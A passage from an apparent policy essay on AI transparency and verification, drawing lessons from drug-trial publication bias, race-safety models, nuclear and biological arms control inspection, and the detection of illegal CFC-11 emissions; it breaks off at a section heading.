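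The attorney general can pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. These reports, like incident reports, are exempt from the public records law, and the public will get only anonymous yearly totals and summaries. This protects the employee and any trade secrets. As a result, a journalist's source may still inform the public better than a protected report does, though officials can do more with the protected report.

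### What regulators' files revealed about drug trials

Nobody can calculate what share of AI incidents or safety tests become public, because nobody outside the companies has a complete list. Publication is easier to measure in medicine, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the plans and results of the trials it ran for that purpose, including the failed ones. Researchers can compare those files with the articles that companies and doctors chose to publish.

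In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) searched for an article matching each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which had 12,564 patients in total. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug had clearly done better than a placebo on the measure chosen in advance, and the other 36 negative or questionable.

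| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. Someone who relied on the journals would have thought that about one trial in 17 failed to show a clear benefit, when about one in two did.

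Missing articles account for only part of the difference. Eleven trials that the FDA did not consider positive were published in journals as positive, often because the article emphasised a different result from the one the researchers had planned to test. The FDA could discover this because it had received the plan before the trial produced any results, but a reader with only the article could not.

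The selection also made the drugs look more effective. Researchers often measure a drug's benefit as the average difference between patients who took it and patients who took a placebo, divided by how much patients' results vary. By this measure, the benefit was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs, it was 11% to 69% too high. All 12 drugs still did better than a placebo in the complete data.

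In 2022 Turner and four colleagues repeated the comparison in *PLOS Medicine*, with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published. Of the other 15, seven were reported in journals as not positive, compared with three of 36 in the earlier study. The measured benefit was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA files, a gap of 0.05, down from 0.10 in the earlier study. In the years between the two groups of drugs, journals and the US government had introduced stricter rules on registering trials and reporting results. These rules may have contributed to the improvement, but comparing two periods can't prove that they did.

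AI companies have a similar motive to publish good results and withhold bad ones, and the *Financial Times* report suggests that this may already affect some papers. The distortion could be smaller than in drug trials because outsiders can rerun some tests on an open-weight model, whereas a doctor can't repeat a drug trial alone. It could also be larger, because AI developers generally don't have to tell a regulator in advance which tests they will run and what would count as a bad result. A regulator who received only the results would find it harder than the FDA did to notice that a company had changed its tests or criteria.

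### Late results on ClinicalTrials.gov

A legal duty to publish doesn't guarantee compliance. Since 2007, US law has required the organisers of many drug trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, generally within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials that were due to report.

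Of 4,209 trials legally required to post results, 1,722 (41%) had done so on time, 964 had posted late, and 1,523 (36%) had posted nothing when the researchers looked. The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allowed. Drug companies were more likely to comply than universities and other organisers outside industry and government. The government could have fined offenders more than $10,000 a day, but the researchers found no sign that it had fined anyone.

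DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because organisers also have to register each trial near its start. The website therefore publicly lists trials whose results are overdue. California's law creates no such list for AI incidents. If a developer fails to report an incident, no public record shows that a report is missing, and the state may find out only if a victim, an employee or an outside researcher discloses it.

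## Whether knowing more about a rival makes a race safer

A company that publishes its incidents and test results informs its competitors as well as the public. Supporters of all four positions assume that this affects how carefully competitors behave, but they disagree about whether it makes them more or less careful. A developer that learns its rival is far behind can slow down without losing its lead, while one that learns its rival is level with it may hurry.

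### A model of speed against caution

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this problem mathematically as a race between two states to develop a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a research capability that is fixed during the race, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution takes resources away from speed, so a state's performance is its capability minus its caution.

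Only the winner uses the technology. Its caution is also its chance of using the technology successfully, and if it fails, the disaster harms both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins and succeeds, it gets 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. At η = 1, a state considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each state therefore tries to maximise:

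(own caution × own chance of winning) + (1 − η) × (rival's caution × rival's chance of winning)

The chance of winning depends on the two states' performance, k₁ and k₂:

Chance that state 1 wins = e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2, and 88% of the time if m is 20. When m is higher, a state gains more by cutting corners, so the risk of disaster is usually higher too.

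Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each knows only its own. In the third, both capabilities are public.

### Level rivals and distant rivals

The solution for public capabilities is simplest when even the smallest lead decides the race. The leader's caution then equals the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. The laggard's caution is the leader's multiplied by 1 − η. If η is 0.9, this gives:

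| Gap in capability | Leader's caution | Laggard's caution | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0.10 | 0% |

Rivals who learn from public information that they are far apart compete less, but those who learn that they are level abandon caution to get ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their worked case, with η at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, this happens when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, a small lead matters less, so rivals who know they are evenly matched have less reason to take risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in the early stages of research, when nobody knows what will work, and more decisive near the end.

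They also find that states are at least as safe when none knows its own capability as when each knows only its own. This has little practical use because developers generally have some idea of their own capability.

### An example with two levels of capability

A simpler version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the two effects can balance. Suppose two developers are each equally likely to have low or high capability, and high is 2 units above low. Let η be 1, so that each developer maximises its caution times its chance of winning, and let m be 8.

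When two rivals are at the same level, an extra 0.01 of caution lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. If both levels are public, the best choice for each of these rivals is a caution of 0.25. A high-level developer that knows its rival is low-level can be fully cautious and still win almost every time.

If the levels are hidden, a high developer doesn't know whether its rival is high or low. It will almost certainly beat a low rival and has an even chance against a high one, so it wins 75% of the time overall. Extra caution hurts it only against a high rival, and its best choice of caution is 0.75. A low developer can win only against another low one, and chooses 0.25.

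| Pairing | Probability | Caution, levels hidden | Caution, levels public | Disaster, hidden | Disaster, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 25% | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 75% | 75% |
| Both high | 25% | 0.75 each | 0.25 each | 25% | 75% |
| One of each | 50% | High 0.75, low 0.25 | High 1, low 0.13 | 25% | Almost 0% |
| Average | | | | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Publicity makes the uneven race safe and the race between two high developers much more dangerous. With these numbers, the effects cancel out.

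If m is 4 instead of 8, the average risk is about 13% when capability levels are hidden and 25% when they are public. High-capability developers are then fully cautious even when they can't see their rivals' levels, so making levels public can hardly make uneven races safer. But two high-capability developers still halve their caution when they can see each other's levels. In the paper's worked case, by contrast, a less decisive race favoured making levels public. The two cases differ in how capabilities are spread and slightly in enmity, so a government couldn't decide whether to publish capabilities just by judging how decisive the race is.

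### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

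By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 proved what the Soviet Union could do. The two countries were close in the race. The United States gave its delayed satellite project a higher priority and launched a satellite four months later.

The missile case supports verification more than it supports publicity. Khrushchev's claim was public, but it was false, and other states couldn't check it. The case also fits the model imperfectly. The United States knew by 1961 that it was far ahead, yet it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to show how the model works, so the examples aren't evidence of how often states behave this way.

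### Bostrom's separate kinds of openness

The model deals only with knowledge of capabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), also considered what happens when developers share other things:

| Subject | Bostrom's judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Good in the short term, but possibly dangerous later | More developers reach the frontier, so the leader finds it harder to pause |
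| Safety methods | Good, if they don't reveal too much else | Outsiders can correct a developer's optimism about its own system |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may become more intense |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

Bostrom's main concern about sharing science and code is that the leading developer can no longer be cautious without being overtaken. Suppose a developer has finished an advanced system but needs another six months to make it safe. It can wait if its competitors are a year behind, but if they have the same algorithms and are a month behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to a less careful developer. A leader with close rivals would also risk its lead by using a safety method that makes its system much slower.

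Nick Bostrom's concern about publishing capabilities comes partly from an earlier model he developed with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as the extreme case of their own model, which allows for luck. The concern is therefore weaker if luck plays a larger part in research.

Even sharing safety methods may do harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a study of races between states, finds that when states hold back their riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce the overall danger only slightly or even increase it. A state that had considered a system too dangerous to use might start using it once somebody published a partial fix.

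Bostrom thought openness about science might do little harm if advanced AI were still far away, because the methods would spread anyway before they mattered. A developer could then stop publishing at the critical stage. But if it can stop whenever it likes, its openness doesn't assure anyone that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both become more guarded since he wrote.

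### Informing a rival and equipping one

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning about a rival's capability doesn't make a state any more capable. A credible test score for a developer's best internal system provides nearly this kind of information. Competitors learn how far ahead the developer is but get little help in catching up, beyond what they may gain from knowing that a result is possible. OpenAI's perplexity figures were largely this kind of information.

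A published research paper can also give a rival a better training method, and published weights give it a finished model to use or improve. This changes the gap between the competitors, which the race model treats as fixed.

Take a case from the first table in which even the smallest lead decides the race, η is 0.9 and the leader is ahead by 0.9. The leader can be fully cautious. If it publishes only a credible test score, the gap stays at 0.9 and it can remain fully cautious. If it publishes methods that reduce the gap to 0.3, its best choice of caution falls from 1 to 0.33, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 67%.

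Published weights may also help a rival speed up without showing it how far behind it is, because they don't reveal what stronger models the developer is keeping back. The rival could overestimate or underestimate the gap.

Helping a rival catch up can make a race safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if rival states are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, the laggard will use a risky technology to gain an advantage, so helping it catch up lowers the shared risk. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it won't use the technology until it has caught up, so helping it could add another dangerous user.

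It is hard to say which of these describes American and Chinese AI development. No one knows how to convert a benchmark lag of some months into the gap used in these models, and no one has measured η.

### More than two developers, and more than one prize

Real races usually have more than two competitors. In the example with low and high capability, the chance of a tie for the lead rises from 50% with two developers to 84% with five, so publicity would reveal a close race much more often. Bostrom adds that a larger group of capable developers is more likely to include one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

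Published research also reaches every competitor. If the leading American company released a paper to show Chinese companies that they were far behind, it would also give the research to its American competitors. The gap between the two countries could remain large while the gaps between American companies became very small.

The model also assumes that only the winner receives a prize. But AI companies can earn money from models that are months behind the best. Moonshot, for example, has customers even though Kimi K3.1 Pro is not at the frontier. If coming second still earns money, developers have less reason to take extreme risks. They may still take such risks if they believe that whoever first builds superintelligence will control everything that follows.

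The race in the model also happens only once. Competitors who meet repeatedly can make agreements and punish anyone who breaks them, but they need information about each other to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information could play a different and more helpful role there.

### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard in a race agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both shares and inspects civilian nuclear technology.

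When the rewards of winning are high, the leader and the laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, the laggard has a good chance of winning and would rather race. If it is too large, the leader sees little threat and has no reason to share.

An invented example shows how narrow the range can be. Winning is worth 100 to either side. Racing gives the laggard useful technology worth 5 even if it loses. If the leader shared its discoveries, the laggard would gain 25 and the leader would be worse off by 10.

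- The laggard prefers the deal if 100 times its chance of winning, plus 5, is less than 25. Its chance must be below 20%.
- The leader prefers the deal if 100 times the laggard's chance is more than 10. The chance must be above 10%.

The leader and the laggard can therefore agree only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 10% and 20%. Below 10%, the leader refuses to share, and the laggard races anyway because it gains something from the research.

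Stafford and Trager find that sharing discoveries with a laggard can end a race where paying it to stop would not. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind, and eventually the leader can end the payments without fear of a new race. If the leader keeps sharing discoveries, the laggard can still threaten to race again. They also find that such a deal doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

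This logic favours sharing on conditions. Once the leader publishes a method, it can't withdraw that method from a country that breaks the agreement, though it can withhold later ones. If it publishes voluntarily, it gives away something it could have traded for restraint. The AI Futures Project's treaty would combine publication with limits on development, which is closer to the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, but countries and companies that had promised nothing could also use what was published.

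### When inspection exposes too much

Any agreement to restrain development has to let each side check on the other, and these checks can reveal more than whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough about a state that it would probably get caught if it cheated, but not so much that the other side would do better to break the agreement and use the information to attack or outbuild it.

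Suppose inspectors need a 70% chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating, but the most intrusive inspection a state can safely allow gives them only 50%. No agreement is then possible, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race. An instrument that raised the detection rate to 80% without revealing anything else would make an agreement possible.

In Coe and Vaynman's example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The Iraqi government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, other countries could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 invasion.

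In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always find a workable agreement if monitoring reveals nothing useful for attack, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result assumes that sufficiently open inspections would be certain to detect cheating, but an inspector could not guarantee detecting a small AI project on scattered chips. In an appendix, they extend the model to let both states arm and report that the main results still hold.

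Their argument gives a reason to think that publication and verification complement each other. They expect inspections to be less threatening to a state if much of the relevant information is already public and civilian companies run the sites. This supports the AI Futures Project's view that publication leaves inspectors less to steal. But almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. If a data centre also runs military or intelligence work, an inspector might learn about that work or how to sabotage the site, even if every research paper were public.

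Confidential inspection is designed to avoid this problem by telling the other side only whether a developer is complying. That answer need not reveal how capable the developer is, and it doesn't give a rival any methods. It concerns the developer's conduct, which the states in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues can't observe or make agreements about.

Information about each other's conduct could be very valuable to level rivals. In the example with m at 8, two developers who know they are level each choose a caution of 0.25 and have an even chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.125 each. If both were fully cautious, their chances would still be even, but each could expect 0.5. Neither can safely choose full caution alone, because the other could then reduce its own caution to about 0.79, win 84% of the time and expect about 0.67. Both would gain from a promise of full caution,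 but only if each could check that the other was keeping it. The AI Futures Project's argument that public logs would remove companies' motive to cheat also depends on rivals seeing each other's conduct, but those logs would also give rivals information they could use in their own development.

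## What arms control and the ozone treaty show about open sources and inspection

Governments that distrust each other have spent decades checking on each other's nuclear weapons, biological laboratories and production of gases that damage the ozone layer. They learned some of what they wanted to know from journals, satellites and air samples, but they needed declarations or inspectors for the rest.

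### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after dropping the first atomic bomb on Japan, the United States published the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of how it had built the weapon. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on histories of the period, officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about something so important, and they expected the Soviet Union to get most of the information anyway. The account also showed tens of thousands of former employees what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret.

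General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, cared most about protecting its advanced technical secrets, which the report left out. His critics thought that even an outline of the American programme would save a rival time. The historian Michael Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong". Soviet engineers used the report as a guide to ways of separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for thousands of new staff. Its omissions also hinted at methods that probably wouldn't work.

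Spies filled in many of the gaps. They passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union, including the design of the American plutonium bomb, which arrived from two sources. The second copy reassured Soviet leaders that the first was not American disinformation. The spies probably saved the Soviet Union time, although it could have built a bomb within a few years without them.

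The stolen design also weakened a physical control. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, which made it slow and expensive for the Soviet Union to build the simpler uranium bomb. But the poorer Soviet ore was good enough to make plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to build a bomb with it. As MIRI fears, published algorithms could weaken a limit on AI chips in the same way, though they would weaken it less if progress comes mainly from using more computing power.

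No inspection regime existed in 1945, and the United States got no Soviet disclosure in return for the report. Closed AI companies that publish selected results are in a similar position, because revealing which approach worked can save a competitor months even if the details of the method are left out.

### What Flerov inferred from missing articles

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin recommending that Soviet research resume. The Nuclear Museum lists letters from him that year to both Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov. Flerov was well placed to notice the gap because he and a colleague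 had discovered in 1940 that uranium can split spontaneously.

Flerov could notice the missing articles only because nuclear physicists normally published their results. Physics Today (1976) recounts that British scientists before the war found scientific secrecy alien. Even those who felt most responsible for the consequences of their discoveries thought secrecy would hold back and corrupt science.

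A Soviet reader could also have put the gap down to general wartime caution. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, to keep even indirectly useful data from the enemy. The *Physical Review*, a leading journal, had so little new research to print that it went from two issues a month to one. Only intelligence reports confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, and the Soviet authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943.

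AI companies now have strong commercial reasons to publish less, so their silence is weaker evidence of a secret project than the physicists' silence was. If a company stops publishing on a training method, it may have found something dangerous or profitable, or dropped the subject. An inspector with the right to question the company could find out which.

### How nuclear inspectors use open sources

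Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the material and sites that states had declared. That year, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built an undeclared nuclear programme alongside its declared one. Inspectors could have verified everything Iraq had declared and still missed the undeclared programme.

In response, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that states began adopting in 1997. States that adopt it must provide much more information about their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. The IAEA also learned to use more public information, including scientific papers, trade databases, news and social media. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) report that the agency uses open sources to evaluate states' declarations under the protocol, research illicit nuclear trade and support inspections. Staff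 also routinely use commercial satellite images to check states' information and plan visits, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*.

Suppose a state has declared no work on enriching uranium, but its scientists publish a paper on part of an enrichment machine. The paper doesn't prove that the state has broken a rule, since the work may be theoretical or have another use. The agency therefore needs its right to ask the state for an explanation, and it can request access to the laboratory if the answer is unconvincing.

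In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed secret nuclear work in Iran. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA then carried out inspections, found that Iran had violated its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, which later imposed sanctions. The opposition group wanted to bring down the Iranian government, so other countries had reason to doubt its claims. They could rely more on the inspectors, but the inspectors might not have looked without the group's disclosure.

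North Korea shows the limits of monitoring from open sources alone. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have had no access to the country since April 2009, so the agency relies on satellite images and public information. According to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, the agency's director general reported in 2022 that he could not confirm whether the facilities were operating, how they were designed or what the activities there were for.

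Even inspectors with good access struggle to show that a state has declared everything. In 2024, 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material.

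An AI inspectorate could use papers, job advertisements and satellite images in much the same way, to decide which data centre to visit and what to ask there. The Iraqi case also suggests that governments should create a verification system even if it is imperfect, since they could strengthen the IAEA after 1991 partly because it already existed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that governments do the same for AI, starting with an incomplete system that has enough authority and precedent for them to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

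### New START and the warheads inside a missile

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could already count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but satellite images do not show how many warheads a missile carries. The two countries therefore exchanged data about their forces and checked the data by inspecting each other's bases.

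An invented example shows how these measures worked together. A country has 100 missiles, each carrying between one and ten warheads. Its rival can tell from satellite images only that there are between 100 and 1,000 warheads. The country then declares that every missile carries four, or 400 in total. If it has secretly put more on 20 of them, inspectors who open ten missiles chosen at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

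The declaration makes these few visits much more useful, because a single missile carrying more warheads than declared shows that the declaration is false. Without a declaration, inspectors who found a missile with eight warheads could only improve their estimate of the total.

Wasil and colleagues note that an earlier treaty, START I, also stationed inspectors around the clock at certain facilities, where they checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. New START replaced this with periodic visits and data exchanges, perhaps because permanent monitoring was expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then.

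Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia barred them. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads and launchers, but neither could send inspectors to confirm it. In the example, the rival could still count the 100 missiles from space but could no longer rule out that they carried up to 600 extra warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026, ending both the limits and the legal right to data and inspections.

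Outsiders face a similar problem with a data centre. They can see the building and estimate its power supply, but they can't see what its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues propose that developers declare their work and inspectors repeat a random sample of it, which resembles New START's combination of declarations and spot checks.

But AI inspectors would have a harder job than weapons inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspection can expose too much. Covering warheads helps with this, because inspectors can still count them without learning how they work. Nobody can count training runs by looking at a rack of chips, so AI inspectors would need equipment that both sides trust. A developer could also start a forbidden run minutes after the inspectors left, while loading warheads onto missiles takes time and heavy equipment.

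Open publication has one advantage over inspection. Russia could end American inspections by refusing to let inspectors in, but a government that falls out with its rival can only stop publishing new papers and weights, and can't take back those that people have already downloaded.

### Open Skies and the value of a shared photograph

Under the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photographed it with cameras they had inspected in advance. Representatives of the observed country were on board. Both countries received the images, and any other member could buy copies.

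The United States left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left the following year. American critics also argued that commercial satellites had made the flights redundant, since anyone could now buy detailed pictures without the other side's permission. The argument is strongest for the United States, which also has its own spy satellites.

Supporters of Open Skies replied that many members had no satellites and would otherwise have to rely on pictures a more powerful ally chose to show them, or buy images from a foreign company that could refuse to sell. Under the treaty, they could choose where to fly, and the observed country could not easily claim the pictures were forged, because its own officers had been on the aircraft. Governments could also show the images in public without revealing what their spy satellites could see.

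Another example with invented numbers shows the value of authentication. A small country thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is massing forces in violation of an agreement. A powerful ally says the neighbour is doing so. The ally would make this accusation with probability 0.90 if it were true, but also with probability 0.30 if it were false, because it has political reasons to accuse the neighbour. The accusation raises the small country's estimate from 10% to 25%. A photograph from a shared flight would appear to show the forces with probability 0.60 if they were there and 0.01 if they weren't. Seeing such a photograph instead would raise the estimate from 10% to 87%.

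Information that is of little use to a superpower can therefore be very useful to everyone else. Most countries have no frontier AI company and no test centre like CAISI. When CAISI reports that Chinese models are easy to misuse, a third country may wonder whether commercial rivalry influenced the choice of tests. It would have more reason to believe a test that American and Chinese laboratories ran together on the same published weights.

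### Biological weapons reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Since 1987 members have instead promised to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. One of the measures encourages scientists to publish research relevant to the convention, on the theory that open work makes other countries less suspicious.

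Many governments file no report in a given year. Some lack the staff to prepare one, so a missing report is weak evidence that a country is hiding something. Filed reports are also weak evidence of compliance, because nobody visits the laboratories to check them. A government with a secret weapons programme can list its legitimate laboratories, encourage their scientists to publish, and leave out the ones working on weapons.

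The Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons when the reports began. Wasil and colleagues point out that the convention failed to detect the programme, which became known through defectors. They attribute this failure to the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting.

The reports can still help if other evidence turns up. If a defector describes a laboratory, officials can check whether the government declared it, and a false or missing entry makes an innocent explanation harder to believe. Without such evidence, the reports give no sign of an undeclared laboratory. The public register of drug trials, by contrast, shows which results are overdue.

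States could have given the biological weapons convention stronger powers. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can request an inspection at 12 hours' notice, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. But the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological convention because it feared exposing companies' proprietary information. AI companies object to inspectors for the same reason.

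The biological case is most relevant to AI research that needs few people and little equipment. A small team looking for a more efficient training method may look the same as teams doing permitted work, just as a small biological weapons laboratory may look the same as a legitimate one. An agreement that relied on annual reports about such work would probably catch careless violators but not determined ones.

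### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

The ozone treaty is the best example of open science detecting a violation that official reports had missed. The Montreal Protocol required countries to phase out production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. One of them, CFC-11, was widely used in insulating foam, and old foam still leaks it. Governments report their production to the treaty's secretariat, which has no inspectors of its own. According to those reports, the world had produced almost no CFC-11 since 2006.

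Scientists independently measure CFC-11 in the air at remote sites. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that its concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then fell only about half as fast. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year (about 25%), from about 54,000 to 67,000.

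They then considered other explanations:

- Old foam might have been leaking faster. But for this to explain the measurements, the share of stored CFC-11 that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years, which they thought improbable.
- Changes in air circulation might have slowed the destruction of the gas. More detailed simulations suggested that this could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it.
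- Factories might have made CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to a northern source. After 2012, an observatory in Hawaii began to record high levels of CFC-11 at the same times as high levels of other industrial gases, when winds blew from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

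Scientists needed the official reports to reach this conclusion, even though at least one of the reports was probably wrong. If governments had never had to phase out CFC-11 and report their production, scientists would have seen emissions rise but no sign that anyone had broken a rule.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location with frequent measurements at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, they estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The whole increase from eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because too few stations take frequent measurements near other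 possible sources.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, looked for the users of CFC-11. Its *We trace massive emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical to China* describes the group's evidence that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were using the chemical to make foam. In June 2018, a month after the first paper, UN Environment (2018) acknowledged that investigations by the group and the *New York Times* pointed to factories in China, and called for decisive action.

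### What governments did about it

The Montreal Protocol's members responded later that year with *Decision XXX/3*. They asked their scientific panel for a report and told every member to enforce the phase-out and disclose possible violations, but did not name China. Montzka and Rigby, two of the scientists who had exposed the problem, helped write the panel's official final account, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021).

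China carried out the inspections itself. According to the Government of China's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), officials destroyed two illegal factories in July 2018 and a third in May 2019. They inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan. In 2019 they inspected another 656 and sent samples from 37 for laboratory tests.

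These inspections turned up far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied. At the three factories, officials found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and 248 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, its main raw material. That much carbon tetrachloride could make at most about 221 tonnes of CFC-11, for a total of 264 tonnes. This is less than 4% of the 7,000 extra tonnes that Rigby and colleagues estimated for a single year. (The factories could have restocked many times a year, so their annual output may have been much higher.)

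In May 2019 a Chinese ministry body said that the inspections had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam and that significant consumption was "impossible", according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019). The air measurements are hard to reconcile with this. A government that inspects its own companies may miss violations or have reasons to play them down, but in this case outsiders could check independently.

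Outsiders could also check whether the problem had stopped. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for perhaps 60% of the decline from the 2014–2017 average, though the uncertainty is large. Tougher enforcement there and elsewhere probably caused the decline, although nobody has identified all the factories.

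The discovery came about five years after emissions began to rise, and enforcement could not undo all the damage. By 2020, companies had probably put between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 into foam. This gas will leak for many years, and open weights are just as hard to recall.

Governments have been slow to fill the gaps in the monitoring network. In *Decision XXXI/3* (2019), members of the Montreal Protocol asked their scientists to identify regions with poor coverage. Six years later the treaty's executive secretary, Megumi Seki, still called closing the gap a vital step, according to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026) lists ten suitable locations, including some in southern Asia, the Middle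 East and South America. Of the five countries officials had consulted, Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had expressed interest. A fund to support pilot projects was set up only in June 2026.

The factories published nothing, but publicly funded scientists measured their emissions, so the public record did not depend on the goodwill of anyone under suspicion. In AI, this is closer to CAISI testing downloaded models, or Von Arx and her colleagues tracing OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, than to a company publishing its own papers.

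### Whether AI development leaves a comparable trace

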